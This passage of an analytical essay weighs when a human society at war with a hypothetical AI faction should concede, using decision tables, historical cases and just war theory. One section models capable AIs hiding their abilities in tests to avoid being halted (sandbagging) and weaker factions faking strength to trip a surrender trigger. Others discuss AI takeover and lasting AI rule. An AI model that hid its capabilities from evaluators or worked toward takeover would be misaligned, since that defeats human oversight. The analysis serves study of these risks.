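At the expected rate of two million deaths a year, about 5,500 people die each day, so nearly 150,000 died in the 27 days between the first count and the agreement. Dropping the second count would have saved about half of them, but a single successful raid could then have triggered a surrender.

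On day 173 a brigade at one of the cable sites declares the ceasefire order a forgery and cuts a cable. Its suspicion is reasonable, since an AI faction could probably imitate the deputy chief's voice. Human plotters have forged orders too. On the night of 14 August 1945, Japanese officers who opposed surrender killed the commander of the Imperial Guards and used a false order to occupy the palace. The revolt had collapsed by morning. Hirohito then sent members of his family to armies overseas to confirm that the surrender was real.

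The deputy chief could do something similar by sending two of the certifiers to the brigade with the signed certificate. If that failed, other units could surround the site and cut off its supplies. Lynn notes that when commanders surrender, their soldiers have to comply, but that violence can continue in new forms after a state has yielded. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for the government to stop a disobedient unit, after which the AI systems may treat the unit's attacks as a breach. Three days might be enough for one brigade, but if half the army refused, the government could not offer a ceasefire.

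### Leaving it to leaders, or forcing a vote

A trigger could require a vote on whether to continue the war, rather than a concession. Some made-up numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose conceding saves two million lives compared with fighting on when the trigger is right, and does harm equivalent to losing ten million when it is wrong. Suppose also that leaders deciding alone concede in 20% of the cases where they should and never where they shouldn't, while voters concede in 70% of the cases where they should and 20% of those where they shouldn't.

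| Who decides at the trigger | Average gain in lives if the trigger is wrong 10% of the time | Average gain in lives if it is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 360,000 | 392,000 |
| Voters | 1,060,000 | 1,332,000 |
| Nobody, because conceding is automatic | 800,000 | 1,760,000 |

The automatic rule beats the vote only if the trigger is wrong less than about 7% of the time. If fighting continued through a three-week campaign, about 115,000 people would die before a concession, but counting those deaths raises the threshold only to about 8%. Nobody has tested a trigger for a war against AI, so it would be hard to justify assuming an error rate that low. On these figures, a forced vote is the safer choice.

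The result depends heavily on how well the public judges, and an AI faction could try to interfere by flooding the country with false reports or preventing people in the north from voting. A vote in parliament would be quicker and easier to protect, though many members might share the blame for the war.

A forced review is weaker still. The certifiers would publish their count, and the president would have to answer it in parliament within, say, five days. Leaders could still fight on but would find it harder to hide how badly the war was going. Parliament could also combine the two approaches by making the concession take effect after seven days unless a majority votes to continue. Members who wanted to fight on would then have to say so publicly, and a deadlock would end the war instead of prolonging it.

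### Accepting a simulated war

Some people who think about conflict between AI systems have proposed that enemies agree on a way to predict who would win, such as a detailed simulation, and accept the result instead of fighting. The two sides could instead fight a real war in a small area and treat the outcome as final everywhere. Either way, both would avoid most of the destruction.

A result that gives everything to the winner would be hard to enforce. In the earlier example, the humans have one chance in ten of winning and war would destroy 30% of the stakes, so fighting is worth 0.07 to them and 0.63 to the AI faction. If the humans lose the simulation, they get nothing, so they would do better to fight. The faction would be even more tempted to back out if it lost, because it would be giving up the 0.63 it could expect from fighting. The humans have little reason to accept the contest,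 since the faction probably wouldn't honour the one result that helps them.

A forecast works better if the two sides use it to divide the stakes. If it put the humans' chance of winning at one in ten, they would get 0.10 and the faction 0.90, and both would prefer the settlement to war. But both sides have to believe the forecast. Humans who think their chance is 0.3 want at least 0.21, and they would reject 0.10 unless the forecast persuaded them that their chance was no more than about 0.14.

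The humans could have good reasons to doubt the simulation. The faction might understand it much better than they do and could have tampered with it. Morale is also harder to simulate than military strength, and the 2022 forecasts that Kyiv would fall left it out. An accurate simulation would need both sides' secrets, and revealing a secret can destroy its value. If the humans showed how they planned to cut the cables, for example, the faction could reroute them. Enemies too distrustful to bargain may also be too distrustful to exchange this information.

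A small real war would be harder to rig, but the loser could still dispute what happened. Herodotus describes how Sparta and Argos agreed to settle a border dispute in the sixth century BC with 300 men on each side. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were alive. The Argives ran home and claimed victory because more of them had survived. The Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the enemy dead, and Sparta claimed victory because he had held his ground. The two armies then fought a full battle, which Sparta won after heavy losses on both sides.

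## How a known rule changes what the stronger side does

The parliament in the running example passed its concession rule before the war and published most of it. The AI systems could therefore have known, before they attacked, that the country would ask for terms once it was down to 40 working substations. The risk is that a promise to concede makes attack, threats or bluffing more attractive to the other side. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard. For example, people with fire insurance may take less care with candles.

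The objection rests on three premises: a known rule makes conquest easier, easier conquest leads to more attacks and threats, and the additional attacks may kill more people than the rule saves by shortening each war. All three can be true, but they depend on facts about the faction that the people drafting a rule may not know.

### Whether a rule makes conquest cheaper

A concession rule can hardly save many lives without also sparing the attacker some losses, because it does both by ending the war early. How much it spares the attacker depends on how long the attacker expected the war to last without the rule. A faction that expected the government to fight for another year would avoid heavy losses, while one that expected it to give up within hours would gain nothing from the rule. Denmark's government did give up within hours when Germany invaded in 1940, although it had no concession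 rule.

How much the faction saves when a war ends early also depends on how much it had to lose. In an earlier example, the faction would lose only 0.02 of the stakes by going to war. Ending that war early might spare hundreds of thousands of people but would save the faction almost nothing, so the rule would barely affect its decision to attack. The objection is therefore weakest against a faction that humans can hardly hurt, though such a faction would also offer the worst terms.

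A rule can also reduce what the stronger side gains. Under the minimum terms in the running example, the AI systems get the grid but not the army's weapons or the cable sites, which they might have won in a longer war.

### Whether cheaper conquest brings more attacks

Suppose a faction expects to gain 0.30 of the stakes by attacking the country, after allowing for the chance of defeat, but would lose 0.40 by fighting a war to the end. It does better to leave the country alone. If a rule reduces those losses to 0.05, attacking brings a net gain of 0.25. The rule changes the decision only for factions whose expected gain lies between 0.05 and 0.40, since those expecting more would attack anyway and those expecting less would never attack. Nobody knows how many AI factions would fall in that range.

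When war would do less damage, the two sides can also more easily end up fighting by mistake. In Fearon's version of the bargaining model, a deal becomes impossible once the humans rate their chances of winning above the faction's estimate by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If those losses are 0.30 for the humans and 0.27 for the faction, the estimates can differ by up to 57 percentage points. A rule that cuts the losses to 0.06 and 0.05 lowers that limit to 11 points.

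The same change also helps the society in peacetime. Because the society has less to fear from war, it can refuse some demands that it would otherwise have had to meet.

The siege convention is the closest thing to a large test of this premise, and it is inconclusive. Sieges were common when attackers could expect a town to surrender once its walls were breached, but armies also wanted fortresses to control roads and rivers. We don't know how many sieges there would have been if governors had never surrendered.

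A known rule also has little effect on some causes of war. For example, a faction that expects humans to shut it down may strike first no matter how the humans plan to end the fighting.

### When more attacks cost more than the rule saves

The figures that follow are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose a rule would cut the deaths in a war from 10 million to 2 million, and that the chance of an attack without the rule is 10%. Expected deaths without it are 1 million. If the chance of attack with the rule is q, expected deaths are 2q million, so the rule saves lives only if

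2q < 1, or q < 0.5.

The chance of attack could rise almost fivefold before the rule increased expected deaths. If the chance without the rule were above 20%, the rule would still reduce expected deaths even if it made an attack certain, unless it led to several wars instead of one.

Lives are not the only loss, because more attacks also mean that more people end up under the faction's control. Let S be the harm of living under its terms, measured in millions of lives. Suppose that fighting to the end gives the society a 5% chance of escaping those terms, while the rule gives it none. The rule is then worth having only if

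q(2 + S) < 0.1(10 + 0.95S).

| Harm of subjection, in lives | Highest acceptable chance of attack under the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10 million | 16% |
| 20 million | 13% |
| 40 million | 11% |

A society that thought subjection as bad as 20 million deaths could accept the rule only if it raised the chance of attack from 10% to no more than 13%. Nobody drafting the rule could predict that chance so precisely. If the society thought subjection as bad as 160 million deaths, the rule would be a mistake even if it provoked no attacks, because a 5% chance of avoiding subjection would be worth the 8 million additional deaths.

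The objection is therefore much stronger for people who value staying free. Someone who cares only about deaths would reject the rule only if they believed it made attack several times more likely, but a small increase would be enough for someone who also dreads being ruled by AI.

### Threats made only to collect concessions

A rule can lead a society to lose its freedom even if nobody dies, and judging the rule only by deaths would make this outcome look like a success. Take the faction that would gain 0.30 from an attack but lose 0.40 in a war to the end. The government can ignore its threats, because carrying them out would leave the faction worse off. If a rule cuts that loss to 0.05, the threats become credible. The government may then hand over something valuable to avoid a war that the faction would never have started without the rule.

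Paying once can also lead to further demands. The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle records that the English paid Viking raiders 10,000 pounds in 991, 16,000 in 994, 24,000 in 1002, 36,000 in 1007 and 48,000 in 1012. Four years later the Danish prince Cnut was king of England. The English had no rule that required them to pay, and they were weak for other reasons, but the payments did not buy lasting peace.

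Ransom provides some modern evidence. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, estimated that terrorists' successes in hostage negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries. In the illustration above, a similar increase would raise the chance of attack from 10% to 16–19%. That risk is easily acceptable if only deaths count, but too high for a society that considers subjection as bad as 20 million deaths. The comparison is loose because kidnappers are far weaker than the states they bargain with, and a country might face only one AI faction.

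A threat alone can't trigger the rule in the running example, because the rule depends on the number of working substations, which a threat can't change. A vaguer trigger, such as a finding by the general staff that defeat is likely, would make extortion much easier, because a frightening enough threat might lead the staff to make that finding.

### Strength faked to meet the trigger

A faction might also mislead the people who decide whether a trigger has occurred. Mohseni analyses a version of this problem for a different rule, under which humans halt any AI they find to be highly capable. In the model, each AI is either capable or not and, independently, either aligned with human interests or not. A capable AI can show its ability in tests or hide it, and hiding it reduces the AI's payoff by ζ. Testers detect the hiding with probability η. If humans halt the AI, neither side gets anything.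 If they let it continue, the AI gets V.

Humans would halt an AI that they knew to be capable, because the damage a misaligned one might do outweighs the expected benefit from an aligned one. Hiding therefore pays whenever

(1 − η)V > ζ.

If V is 10, the chance of detection is 30% and hiding reduces the payoff by 2, a capable AI can expect a net gain of 5 from hiding (70% of 10, minus 2). Every capable AI then hides, including the aligned ones, because they also lose if humans halt them. Hiding therefore isn't evidence of bad intentions, and a low test score doesn't show that an AI is weak.

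Suppose that letting a weak AI continue is worth 2 to humans, letting a capable one continue is worth −6 on average, and one AI in five is capable. Humans would get an average of 1.6 per AI with honest tests, but only 0.76 with hiding. The result holds only while capable AIs are fairly rare. With these numbers, if more than about 32% of AIs were capable, humans would no longer let low scorers continue, and AIs would have less reason to hide. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

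A concession rule gives a weak faction a reason to fake strength, because humans concede to a faction that looks likely to win. If a concession is worth W to the faction, faking strength is worthwhile when (1 − η)W > ζ. Mohseni does not discuss this case. Faking strength should usually take more effort and fail more often than hiding it, because a capable AI can hide its ability by answering test questions badly, while a weak faction can't win battles just by deciding to.

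A published trigger makes it much easier for a weaker faction to pass as a stronger one, because it only has to look strong by one measure. In the running example, a weaker faction could use all its forces against substations and disable one every two days instead of every four. The count would then reach 40 after about 51 days instead of 144. If the faction kept up that rate until the second count, the certifiers would sign an accurate certificate, and the country would ask for terms from an enemy that might have run out of drones a week later.

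A few such cases can make an automatic rule do more harm than good. On the earlier figures, a mistaken concession does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, so the rule is worth having only if fewer than one trigger in six is false. If half of all attacking factions are strong and always meet the trigger, the rule reaches that limit when one in five of the weak factions can fake the trigger.

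Leaving 60 days between the two counts instead of 14 would expose many short bursts of effort. It would also lead to about 250,000 deaths in a war that the country really was losing.

A society with both kinds of rule would reward an AI for looking weak while people could still switch it off, and for looking strong once they couldn't. Suppose a group of AI systems did badly in tests before a war and then won every battle in the first month. They might have hidden their ability in the tests, or they might be using up all their resources to look stronger than they are.

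### Promising never to surrender

If a promise to concede invites attack, a promise never to concede might prevent one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argues that a side can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy must expect a hard fight if it attacks. This works only if the enemy knows about the commitment and believes it would be hard to undo. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applies the idea to the American garrison in West Berlin, which was far too small to stop a Soviet attack. It could still deter one, because an attack would kill Americans and leave Washington little choice but to go to war.

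The numerical test also applies to a promise never to surrender. Suppose the chance of attack is 10% without the promise, and the promise would raise the deaths in a war from 10 million to 25 million. It then reduces expected deaths only if it cuts the chance of attack to below 4%.

Several countries have made promises of this kind. The strictest is Article 238 of the *Constitution of Yugoslavia* (1974), which denies everyone the right to "acknowledge or sign an act of capitulation" or to accept the occupation of any part of the country. It also forbids anyone to stop citizens from fighting an invader, and makes all these acts high treason.

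*Забрана капитулације и прихватања окупације, својство припадника оружаних снага* (1973), published in a Belgrade law journal, defended the ban while it was still a draft. It argues that when a whole population fights, there are practically no hopeless situations or wasted sacrifices, because every act of resistance ties down enemy troops. It cites Yugoslav partisans in the Second World War, who found ways out of positions that military experts had judged hopeless. It also argues that the ban should make conquest harder, because an occupier can govern obedient people with few troops by giving orders to local officials, but needs a huge army and its own administration if people refuse to obey.

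An AI faction would face the same difficulty only while it needed people to work for it. The claim that no sacrifice is wasted is also an assumption, and because of it the article doesn't weigh the lives lost. About a million people died in Yugoslavia during the Second World War, many of them killed by other Yugoslavs.

Denmark's standing order of 6 March 1952 requires soldiers to start fighting as soon as an enemy attacks, without waiting for or requesting orders, and to continue even if the enemy threatens reprisals to make them surrender. It warns them to expect forged messages. They must not obey an instruction to stop fighting until they are reasonably certain it comes from a competent authority, and they must not obey authorities the enemy has captured. The order is more limited than its reputation suggests, because a free Danish government can still surrender if it can prove to its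 soldiers that its instruction to surrender is real. The brigade in the running example that refused to believe the ceasefire behaved much as the Danish order requires.

In 1986 six left-wing members of the Danish parliament tried to have the order repealed. In *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om ophævelse af forholdsordren*, Albrechtsen, Olesen and colleagues (1986) trace it to the wish never to repeat 9 April 1940. They argue that the order is suicidal because it would automatically take Denmark into a war it could not win against a determined great power. They also point out that commanders must try to move from defence to attack as soon as possible, which could turn a border incident into a war before politicians had time to talk. They wanted units to withdraw, defend themselves if necessary, and ask the government what to do. The order survived, and according to Politis' *Danish Soldiers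 Will Shoot Back If Invaded*, the Danish Defence Ministry confirmed that it was still in force when President Trump was threatening to take Greenland.

Sweden's promise never to surrender appears in a leaflet, "In case of crisis or war", and is not legally binding. The 2018 edition, quoted by the Estonian research centre ICDS (2018), says "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false", which ICDS calls "vintage Cold War discourse". The 2024 edition, sent to all five million households, says "we will never surrender" and adds that "Any suggestion to the contrary is false". Latin Times (2024), citing the BBC, reports that this warning moved from the middle of the leaflet to one of its first pages, and that the government first produced the leaflet during the Second World War. In that war Sweden let German soldiers cross the country by rail to and from occupied Norway,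 so its refusal to surrender did not rule out concessions.

There is little evidence that any of these provisions has deterred an attack. No foreign power invaded Yugoslavia between its 1974 ban on surrender and its break-up, but the danger of a Soviet invasion had been greatest in the years after 1948. Denmark has had NATO's protection since 1949. Switzerland is a more interesting case, because Germany drew up plans to invade it in the summer of 1940 and never used them. That April, nine days after the invasion of Denmark, the Swiss authorities had told soldiers to treat any report that cast doubt on the country's will to resist as enemy propaganda. But Switzerland also had the Alps, and Germany was already getting useful goods and railway transport from the Swiss. Countries that promise never to surrender may also be the ones that would be hard to conquer anyway.

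The provisions have a more practical use against forged surrenders. The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Download or order the brochure In case of crisis or war* presents the leaflet as advice to residents and lists disinformation campaigns among the threats it should help them resist. In *Treason Denied*, a 1940 newspaper report, Norwegian diplomats blame German agents for repeated fake messages telling a division in south-eastern Norway that the government wanted it to surrender. The diplomats were answering accusations that Norwegian officers had betrayed the country, so they had a reason to blame the Germans. Even so, a country facing an AI faction could adopt the Danish rule on verifying orders without giving up the option of conceding.

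### Protections against an enemy that can predict the rule

Secrecy may be the simplest way to avoid the moral hazard of a concession rule, because the rule can't tempt anyone who doesn't know about it. Unlike a promise never to surrender, it doesn't have to be public to work. But the rule depends on the certifiers and officers who carry it out. If only a few of them know about it, a president can easily ignore it. If all of them know, an AI faction that reads government messages may well find out.

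Suppose the chance of attack is 10% if the rule stays secret and 60% if the faction discovers it. Under the earlier figures, a society that counts only deaths is better off with the rule unless the faction is more than 80% likely to discover it. If the society considers subjection as bad as 20 million deaths, the highest acceptable chance of discovery falls to about 6%.

An AI faction might not need to find a government's written rule to predict when it would concede. Systems that learned from human writing and had access to officials' messages might be able to predict this even if no rule existed. How well they could do so is unknown. If they could do it well, keeping a rule secret would fail, and so would an insincere promise never to surrender. The objection to a written rule would also apply to any society willing to concede, since leaving its intentions unwritten would not hide them.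 Writing a rule would then add to the danger only if it made the society concede earlier or more reliably.

The society could still keep its threshold secret by waiting until the war begins to choose it. Parliament might publish a range of 25 to 45 substations in advance, then have the certifiers draw the threshold by lot in a sealed room without electronic equipment. Even a faction that predicted human behaviour perfectly would know only the odds, so it could not plan a burst of effort to reach exactly 40. However, the lottery would not make conquest harder on average.

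Other protections change what the faction gains or loses, so they can work even if it knows the whole rule. The table continues the example of the faction that would gain 0.30 from an attack.

| What the society does | Faction's gain | Faction's cost | Net result for the faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights to the end | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Concedes at the first attack | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| Concedes after heavy losses | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
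| Concedes after heavy losses, but only on minimum terms | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

A trigger based on losses already suffered forces the faction to fight for months before it gets anything. It also defeats extortion, because a threat alone causes no losses. But a rule that took effect after 500,000 deaths would give the faction a reason to kill 500,000 people as quickly as it could. A better trigger counts something that the faction can destroy only by using up a lot of its own resources, and whose loss kills few people. Substations don't fit the second condition well, because hospitals and water pumps depend on them.

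Minimum terms reduce what the faction can gain, and in the table this makes a profitable attack unprofitable. This works only if the country would really keep fighting when the faction offered less. After five months of war, a government might prefer an offer slightly below the minimum to another year of fighting. A faction that foresaw this would ignore the minimum and still expect 0.30. Minimum terms therefore need some of the firmness that Schelling describes, which parliament could supply by requiring a two-thirds vote to accept anything worse. If the faction plans to cheat, only terms that it has to meet in advance would deter it.

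Keeping the power to retaliate deters a second demand more than it deters the first attack. If the army still holds the cable sites after conceding the grid, the faction risks losing the cables if it threatens the country again. A faction that predicts well will ask whether the government would cut them, since that would restart a war the government had just given up the grid to end. The government could give up that decision in advance with an order on the Danish model, under which the garrisons cut the cables without waiting for the capital if anyone attacks the sites. The objection that Albrechtsen and colleagues raised would still apply, because one night of confusion at a single site could restart the war. Tying the order to an attack on the sites would at least be safer than tying it to a power failure in the north, which a storm could cause.

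## Whether a society may, or must, give up a hopeless defence

Some philosophers think a government has no right to sacrifice other people's lives in a hopeless defence. Others think a people under attack may resist whatever the odds. The dispute belongs to just war theory, the study of when a country may morally go to war and how it may fight. Nearly all of this theory concerns wars between humans, so applying it to an AI faction is an inference.

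### The success requirement

Most versions of just war theory require a war to have a just cause, such as defence against invasion. The war must also be necessary, and it must be proportionate, meaning that it does more good than harm. Many versions also require a reasonable prospect of success, which *Against the Odds* (Lang, 2024) takes to mean a chance that is "not very low". International law does not include this requirement.

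Lang admits that the condition looks perverse at first, because the stronger the attacker, the less right the victim has to fight back. Most people would cheer a cornered man who stood up to a much bigger attacker. But a government that fights with almost no chance of winning may be throwing away the lives of soldiers who fight under orders and civilians who die alongside them.

Philosophers disagree about whether the condition binds a country defending itself. Neilsen describes two camps. Revisionists, such as Helen Frowe, judge wars by the standards of individual self-defence and think it is wrong to seriously endanger bystanders for a defence that will probably fail. Traditionalists think governments should consider the odds but let a strong enough cause override them, especially when a political community's survival is at stake.

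Neilsen argues that Ukraine's defence is a problem for both camps. The revisionist standard implies that Ukraine would have been wrong to fight in February 2022, when experts expected it to lose quickly. If traditionalists can set the success condition aside whenever the cause is good enough, it is unclear why they keep it. Neilsen suggests counting outcomes other than victory as success, such as a ceasefire, keeping most of the country's independence, or weakening the invader. A bolder option is to drop the condition from the decision to go to war and apply it to how armies fight. It would then forbid attacks like the one at the Nek, Gallipoli, in 1915, where officers sent wave after wave of Australians into Turkish machine guns.

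Neilsen recognises that if success can mean anything, a government can always claim afterwards that it succeeded. Fabre (2014) proposes a stricter test in *War Exit*. A country that can no longer achieve its original aim may fight on for a smaller one only if the smaller aim would have justified a war by itself. If an invader wants the whole country and the defenders can now save only 90% of it, they may fight on, provided they would have been entitled to fight an invader who wanted just that 90%.

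Fabre applies the same test to fighting for a better bargaining position. The government of the country of forty million could probably fight on to get safe water for the north, because cutting off millions of people's water would be a just cause for war, but it couldn't fight on merely to avoid looking weak.

### Resistance for the sake of honour

The philosopher Daniel Statman has a different answer to the problem of hopeless resistance. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth 2022) discusses it through a case of Frowe's, in which a woman who can't stop a rapist fights back and breaks his wrist. Nearly everyone thinks she may do this. Statman's explanation is that her resistance still succeeds in protecting her honour.

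Hereth objects that Statman's solution conflicts with the principle that nobody should treat victims of sexual assault as dishonoured. *Feminism, Honor and Self-Defense* defends the solution against this objection. Joseph Bowen's objection that appeals to honour would permit too much harm matters more for war.

The argument from honour is most persuasive when the people resisting would die anyway. Many of the Jews who fought in the Warsaw ghetto in April 1943 expected the Germans to kill them whether they fought or not. But a government that could save two million people by accepting terms would, if it fought on for honour, be sacrificing children, and adults who might not share its idea of honour. Volunteers can decide for themselves whether to die for honour. Neilsen points out that many Ukrainian civilians volunteered, and asks whether a population that wants to fight has the right to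 decide. Lang also gives weight to popular support, as long as the government has told people the odds.

### When a just war must stop

Philosophers have written much more about starting wars than about stopping them. Darrel Moellendorf's *Jus ex Bello* (2008) named the principles for deciding whether and how to end a war. Throughout a war, not just at its start, a government needs a just cause and a reasonable chance of achieving it, and the harm must be proportionate. The government must also keep looking for a diplomatic way out.

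A war that was right to start can fail these conditions later through bad luck alone. Conversely, a country might be wrong to attack a group of AI systems that had done no harm, but right to keep fighting if the systems responded by cutting off power to its hospitals.

Fabre agrees that a country with a just cause must sometimes stop before it has won, but sets a limit on the peace terms it must accept. It has no duty to stop if its people would face mass killing, rape, starvation or enslavement, or "wholesale subjection to a ruthless dictatorship". It may have a duty to accept the loss of some territory if its people would keep their basic rights and the enemy would lay down its arms for good. The terms in the running example, which restore power and water and leave the government in office, seem well within that limit if the AI systems keep to them.

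The duty to stop is partly a duty to the people whom further fighting would kill. Fabre holds that in a human war these people include some enemy soldiers. It is an open question whether anyone can wrong an AI system by destroying it, but even if nobody can, the government still has duties to its own soldiers and civilians, and to people in other countries who live near the data centres it is attacking.

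A government that accepts terms must then decide whether to keep them. Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, draws on the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius to argue that promises made under threat can be binding, though they may not seem so. Enemies make most peace agreements under threat, so if such promises never bound anyone, negotiation could hardly end a war. A faction that threatens to let people freeze can hardly complain of unfairness if the government breaks its promise, but on this argument the government should still usually keep it. Moellendorf allows rare exceptions, such as deceiving an enemy to stop a genocide. The country of forty million would therefore need a very strong reason to sign a peace while secretly planning to cut the cables once its army had recovered.

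### Whether past deaths use up the limit

The earlier calculations left out past deaths because no decision now can undo them. But proportionality is supposed to limit how many deaths a cause can justify, and some philosophers think past deaths must count towards that limit.

Moellendorf describes a war whose cause justifies at most 10,000 deaths. Through bad luck, 10,000 people have already died when the war is nine-tenths won, and finishing it would kill another 1,000. If all deaths count, the country must stop, because the total would reach 11,000. If only future deaths count, it may continue as long as achieving the last tenth of its aim is worth 1,000 deaths.

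Jeff McMahan argues for counting only future deaths, using a case in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Suppose it would be right to kill at most three people to save them. A bystander pulls a switch to send the trolley towards one person instead, but the switch explodes and kills three others. There is time to repair it and try again. Killing one person to save five seems right, even though three have already died. Moellendorf isn't persuaded, because someone who counts the earlier deaths will see this as killing four to save five, which is over the limit.

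Moellendorf mainly objects that counting only future deaths sets no limit on the total. The switch could explode repeatedly, and each new attempt would still look justified. Fabre raises a similar problem with a war that would justify at most 15,000 deaths. It has killed 10,000 people for almost no gain, and winning would take 8,000 more. At the start, the limit protected anyone whose death would take the total above 15,000. If the country continues, 3,000 people lose that protection just because others died first.

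Fabre also rejects the idea that victory would redeem the earlier deaths. If redeeming the dead were by itself a reason to kill, it would justify killing soldiers for something other than the threat they pose. If it counts only when the original cause already justifies fighting, it adds no further reason to fight.

David Rodin takes a position between the two. He holds that a country may be permitted to finish a war even if the war as a whole is wrong.

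How much the missing limit matters depends on how good the forecasts are. Suppose victory is worth 1.5 million deaths, and each campaign kills a million people and has an 80% chance of winning the war. The expected death toll for a country that keeps trying until it wins is 1.25 million (1 million divided by 0.8), which is below 1.5 million. If the first campaign fails, the expected future deaths are still 1.25 million. Someone who counts only future deaths would try again, while someone who counts every death would stop, because the expected total has risen to 2.25 million. The total would exceed 5 million only if the first five campaigns all failed, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3,000.

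If the true chance of winning were 20%, though, the same policy would kill 5 million people on average. A president who wants to keep fighting has a strong incentive to say 80%. A fixed limit on total deaths protects people from such forecasts, but it can be far too strict. If 1.5 million people had died and the country were certain to win with a hundred more deaths, it would still have to give up.

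In a nearly hopeless war, it often does not matter which view is right. Even if past deaths are not counted, the country of forty million would have to value victory at 40 million lives more than the terms to justify fighting on.

### An invasion that would kill nobody

Whether a society must give in also depends on what it would lose by not fighting. Rodin, in *The Myth of National Self-Defence* (2014), doubts that independence alone can justify a war against an invader who will kill people only if they resist. Rodin compares a country with Cadbury, the British chocolate maker that the American company Kraft took over in 2010. Cadbury had been independent for nearly two centuries and had its own traditions and a loyal workforce, but nobody thought its independence was worth a single life.

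Rodin then imagines an armed man who moves into a family's home. He eats their food and makes them work for him, but he won't use violence unless they resist. They could defeat him, though one of their children would probably die. Rodin expects most people to think the parents shouldn't resist unless the man becomes likely to kill someone anyway. By analogy, a government that owes its citizens care must count the deaths an invader would cause in response to resistance, even though the invader would be to blame for them.

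Lang first replies that nobody should trust the intruder. A man who will kill to get a house has shown how little the family's lives matter to him, and resisting may be harder once he has settled in. Suppose resisting would kill one member of a family of four. Submitting would then lead to more deaths on average if he were over 25% likely to kill them all later.

Another reply is that a small act of defence can justify a larger one if the attacker escalates. A person may push a mugger away to keep £50, and may use deadly force if the mugger then tries to kill them. Lang thinks an invaded country may fight for the same reason. Rodin holds that a defender who can foresee that resistance will lead to killing must consider this before resisting at all. They also disagree about whether resistance deters other invaders. Rodin finds little evidence that it does, though many people fear that giving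 in to one invader encourages others, and he thinks resistance may only send aggressors to weaker countries.

Lang concludes that no principle forbids Ukraine from resisting, but that leaders shouldn't make decisions that will predictably lead to mass slaughter unless they expect enslavement or mass killing anyway. Lang says only that it is hard to tell whether permanent political subjection is worth killing to prevent.

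Rodin's argument against resisting applies only to what he calls political aggression, in which the invader wants land, resources or control but leaves people with a working state. He calls aggression genocidal if it threatens the lives, bodies or basic liberty of much of the population, even if the attackers have no wish to destroy them. An AI faction could therefore commit genocidal aggression through indifference, for example by taking the water and electricity that people need to live. In that case, Rodin's argument would not apply.

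### Russell and Hook

In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated in *The New Leader*, an American magazine, whether submitting to Communism would be better than nuclear war. The Russell Archives list the last pair of articles as Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

Russell recalls in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook thought human extinction would be better than Russian rule of the world. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, which may be far better than the past as long as people survive. His example was the Mongol empire, which he considered horrible under Genghis Khan and admirable under Kublai Khan a generation later. Russell conceded that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples, and that his own preference for hope was "not a logical argument".

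Russell may have made Hook's position sound more extreme than it was. In *The Cold War and the West*, Hook (1962) denied that nuclear war would probably destroy humanity and predicted that there would be no such war if the West was ready to fight one. He argued that announcing in advance that the West would rather submit would only make the Soviet Union more demanding. He added that submission would not guarantee survival, because China and the Soviet Union might later fight each other with nuclear weapons, leaving the West "both Red and Dead".

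The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a nuclear war or a Western surrender. This fits Hook's prediction that readiness to fight would prevent war. It also fits Russell's view that a tyranny, unlike extinction, can end, although the Soviet Union never ruled the West.

### Rule that might never end

Russell's Mongol example depends on rulers dying. Genghis Khan died in 1227, and his grandson Kublai took power 33 years later. Human tyrannies also end when soldiers refuse orders, heirs quarrel or foreign armies invade. An AI faction could copy its members rather than let them age, and might need no human soldiers. If it ruled the whole world, no foreign army could remove it.

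Hook described a human version of this problem, in which the only government with nuclear weapons could order a town to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. People had been persuaded to disarm by the argument that nobody could survive a refusal, and Hook expected the same argument to persuade them to obey. An AI faction that controlled food and power could make the same threat at every sign of revolt.

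Still, nobody could know that its rule would last forever. Its members might turn against one another, or come to want something different from what they wanted when they took power. Let R be the chance that people eventually recover their freedom. Give a free future the value 1 and extinction the value 0, and let s be the value of a future in which people never recover. If the years before recovery are few compared with those after it, submission is worth

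R + (1 − R)s.

If s is above zero, submission is better than extinction even if the rule never ends. If s is below zero, it is better only if R is large enough.

Losing governments, however, rarely face a choice between submission and certain extinction. Suppose that fighting on has a 5% chance of victory, a 20% chance of extinction, and a 75% chance of ending in the same submission. Fighting on then changes the outcome in only 25% of cases, and one fifth of those are victories. Submission is therefore better if it is worth more than 0.2 on a scale where extinction is 0 and victory is 1.

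| Value of permanent subjection (s) | Chance of recovery above which submission beats certain extinction | Chance of recovery above which submission beats fighting on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None needed | None needed |
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| −0.1 | 9% | 27% |
| −0.5 | 33% | 47% |
| −1 | 50% | 60% |

The result depends heavily on the risk of extinction. If fighting carried only a 1% risk, submission would have to be worth 0.83 to be the better choice. The calculation ignores deaths in the war, since even millions of deaths are few compared with all future generations. Fabre's duty to stop fighting could still apply, because it is owed partly to the people who would die.

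People will disagree most about s. For most of history, most people lived under rulers they couldn't remove, and nearly all of them wanted to go on living. This suggests that extinction would be better than permanent subjection only if the subjection were much worse than ordinary tyranny, perhaps with constant torture or hunger. Russell recalls in his autobiography that Eleanor Roosevelt said on television she would rather humanity were destroyed than fell under Communism, but the people who lived under Communism seldom seem to have agreed.

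The answer also depends on whether future generations count. Someone who cares only about people alive today would compare their deaths in a defence with the rest of their lives under the faction. It would hardly matter to this person whether the faction ruled for one century or many, because almost everyone alive today would be dead within a hundred years.

The terms of a surrender matter to those who do count future people, because they can change the chance of recovery. A government could ask for a few regions to keep seed, tools, workshops and people who can run a power station without software. A faction that meant to rule forever would probably refuse. If permanent subjection is worth 0 and such terms raised the chance of recovery from 15% to 25%, submitting would become better than fighting on.

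## Who may concede on a society's behalf

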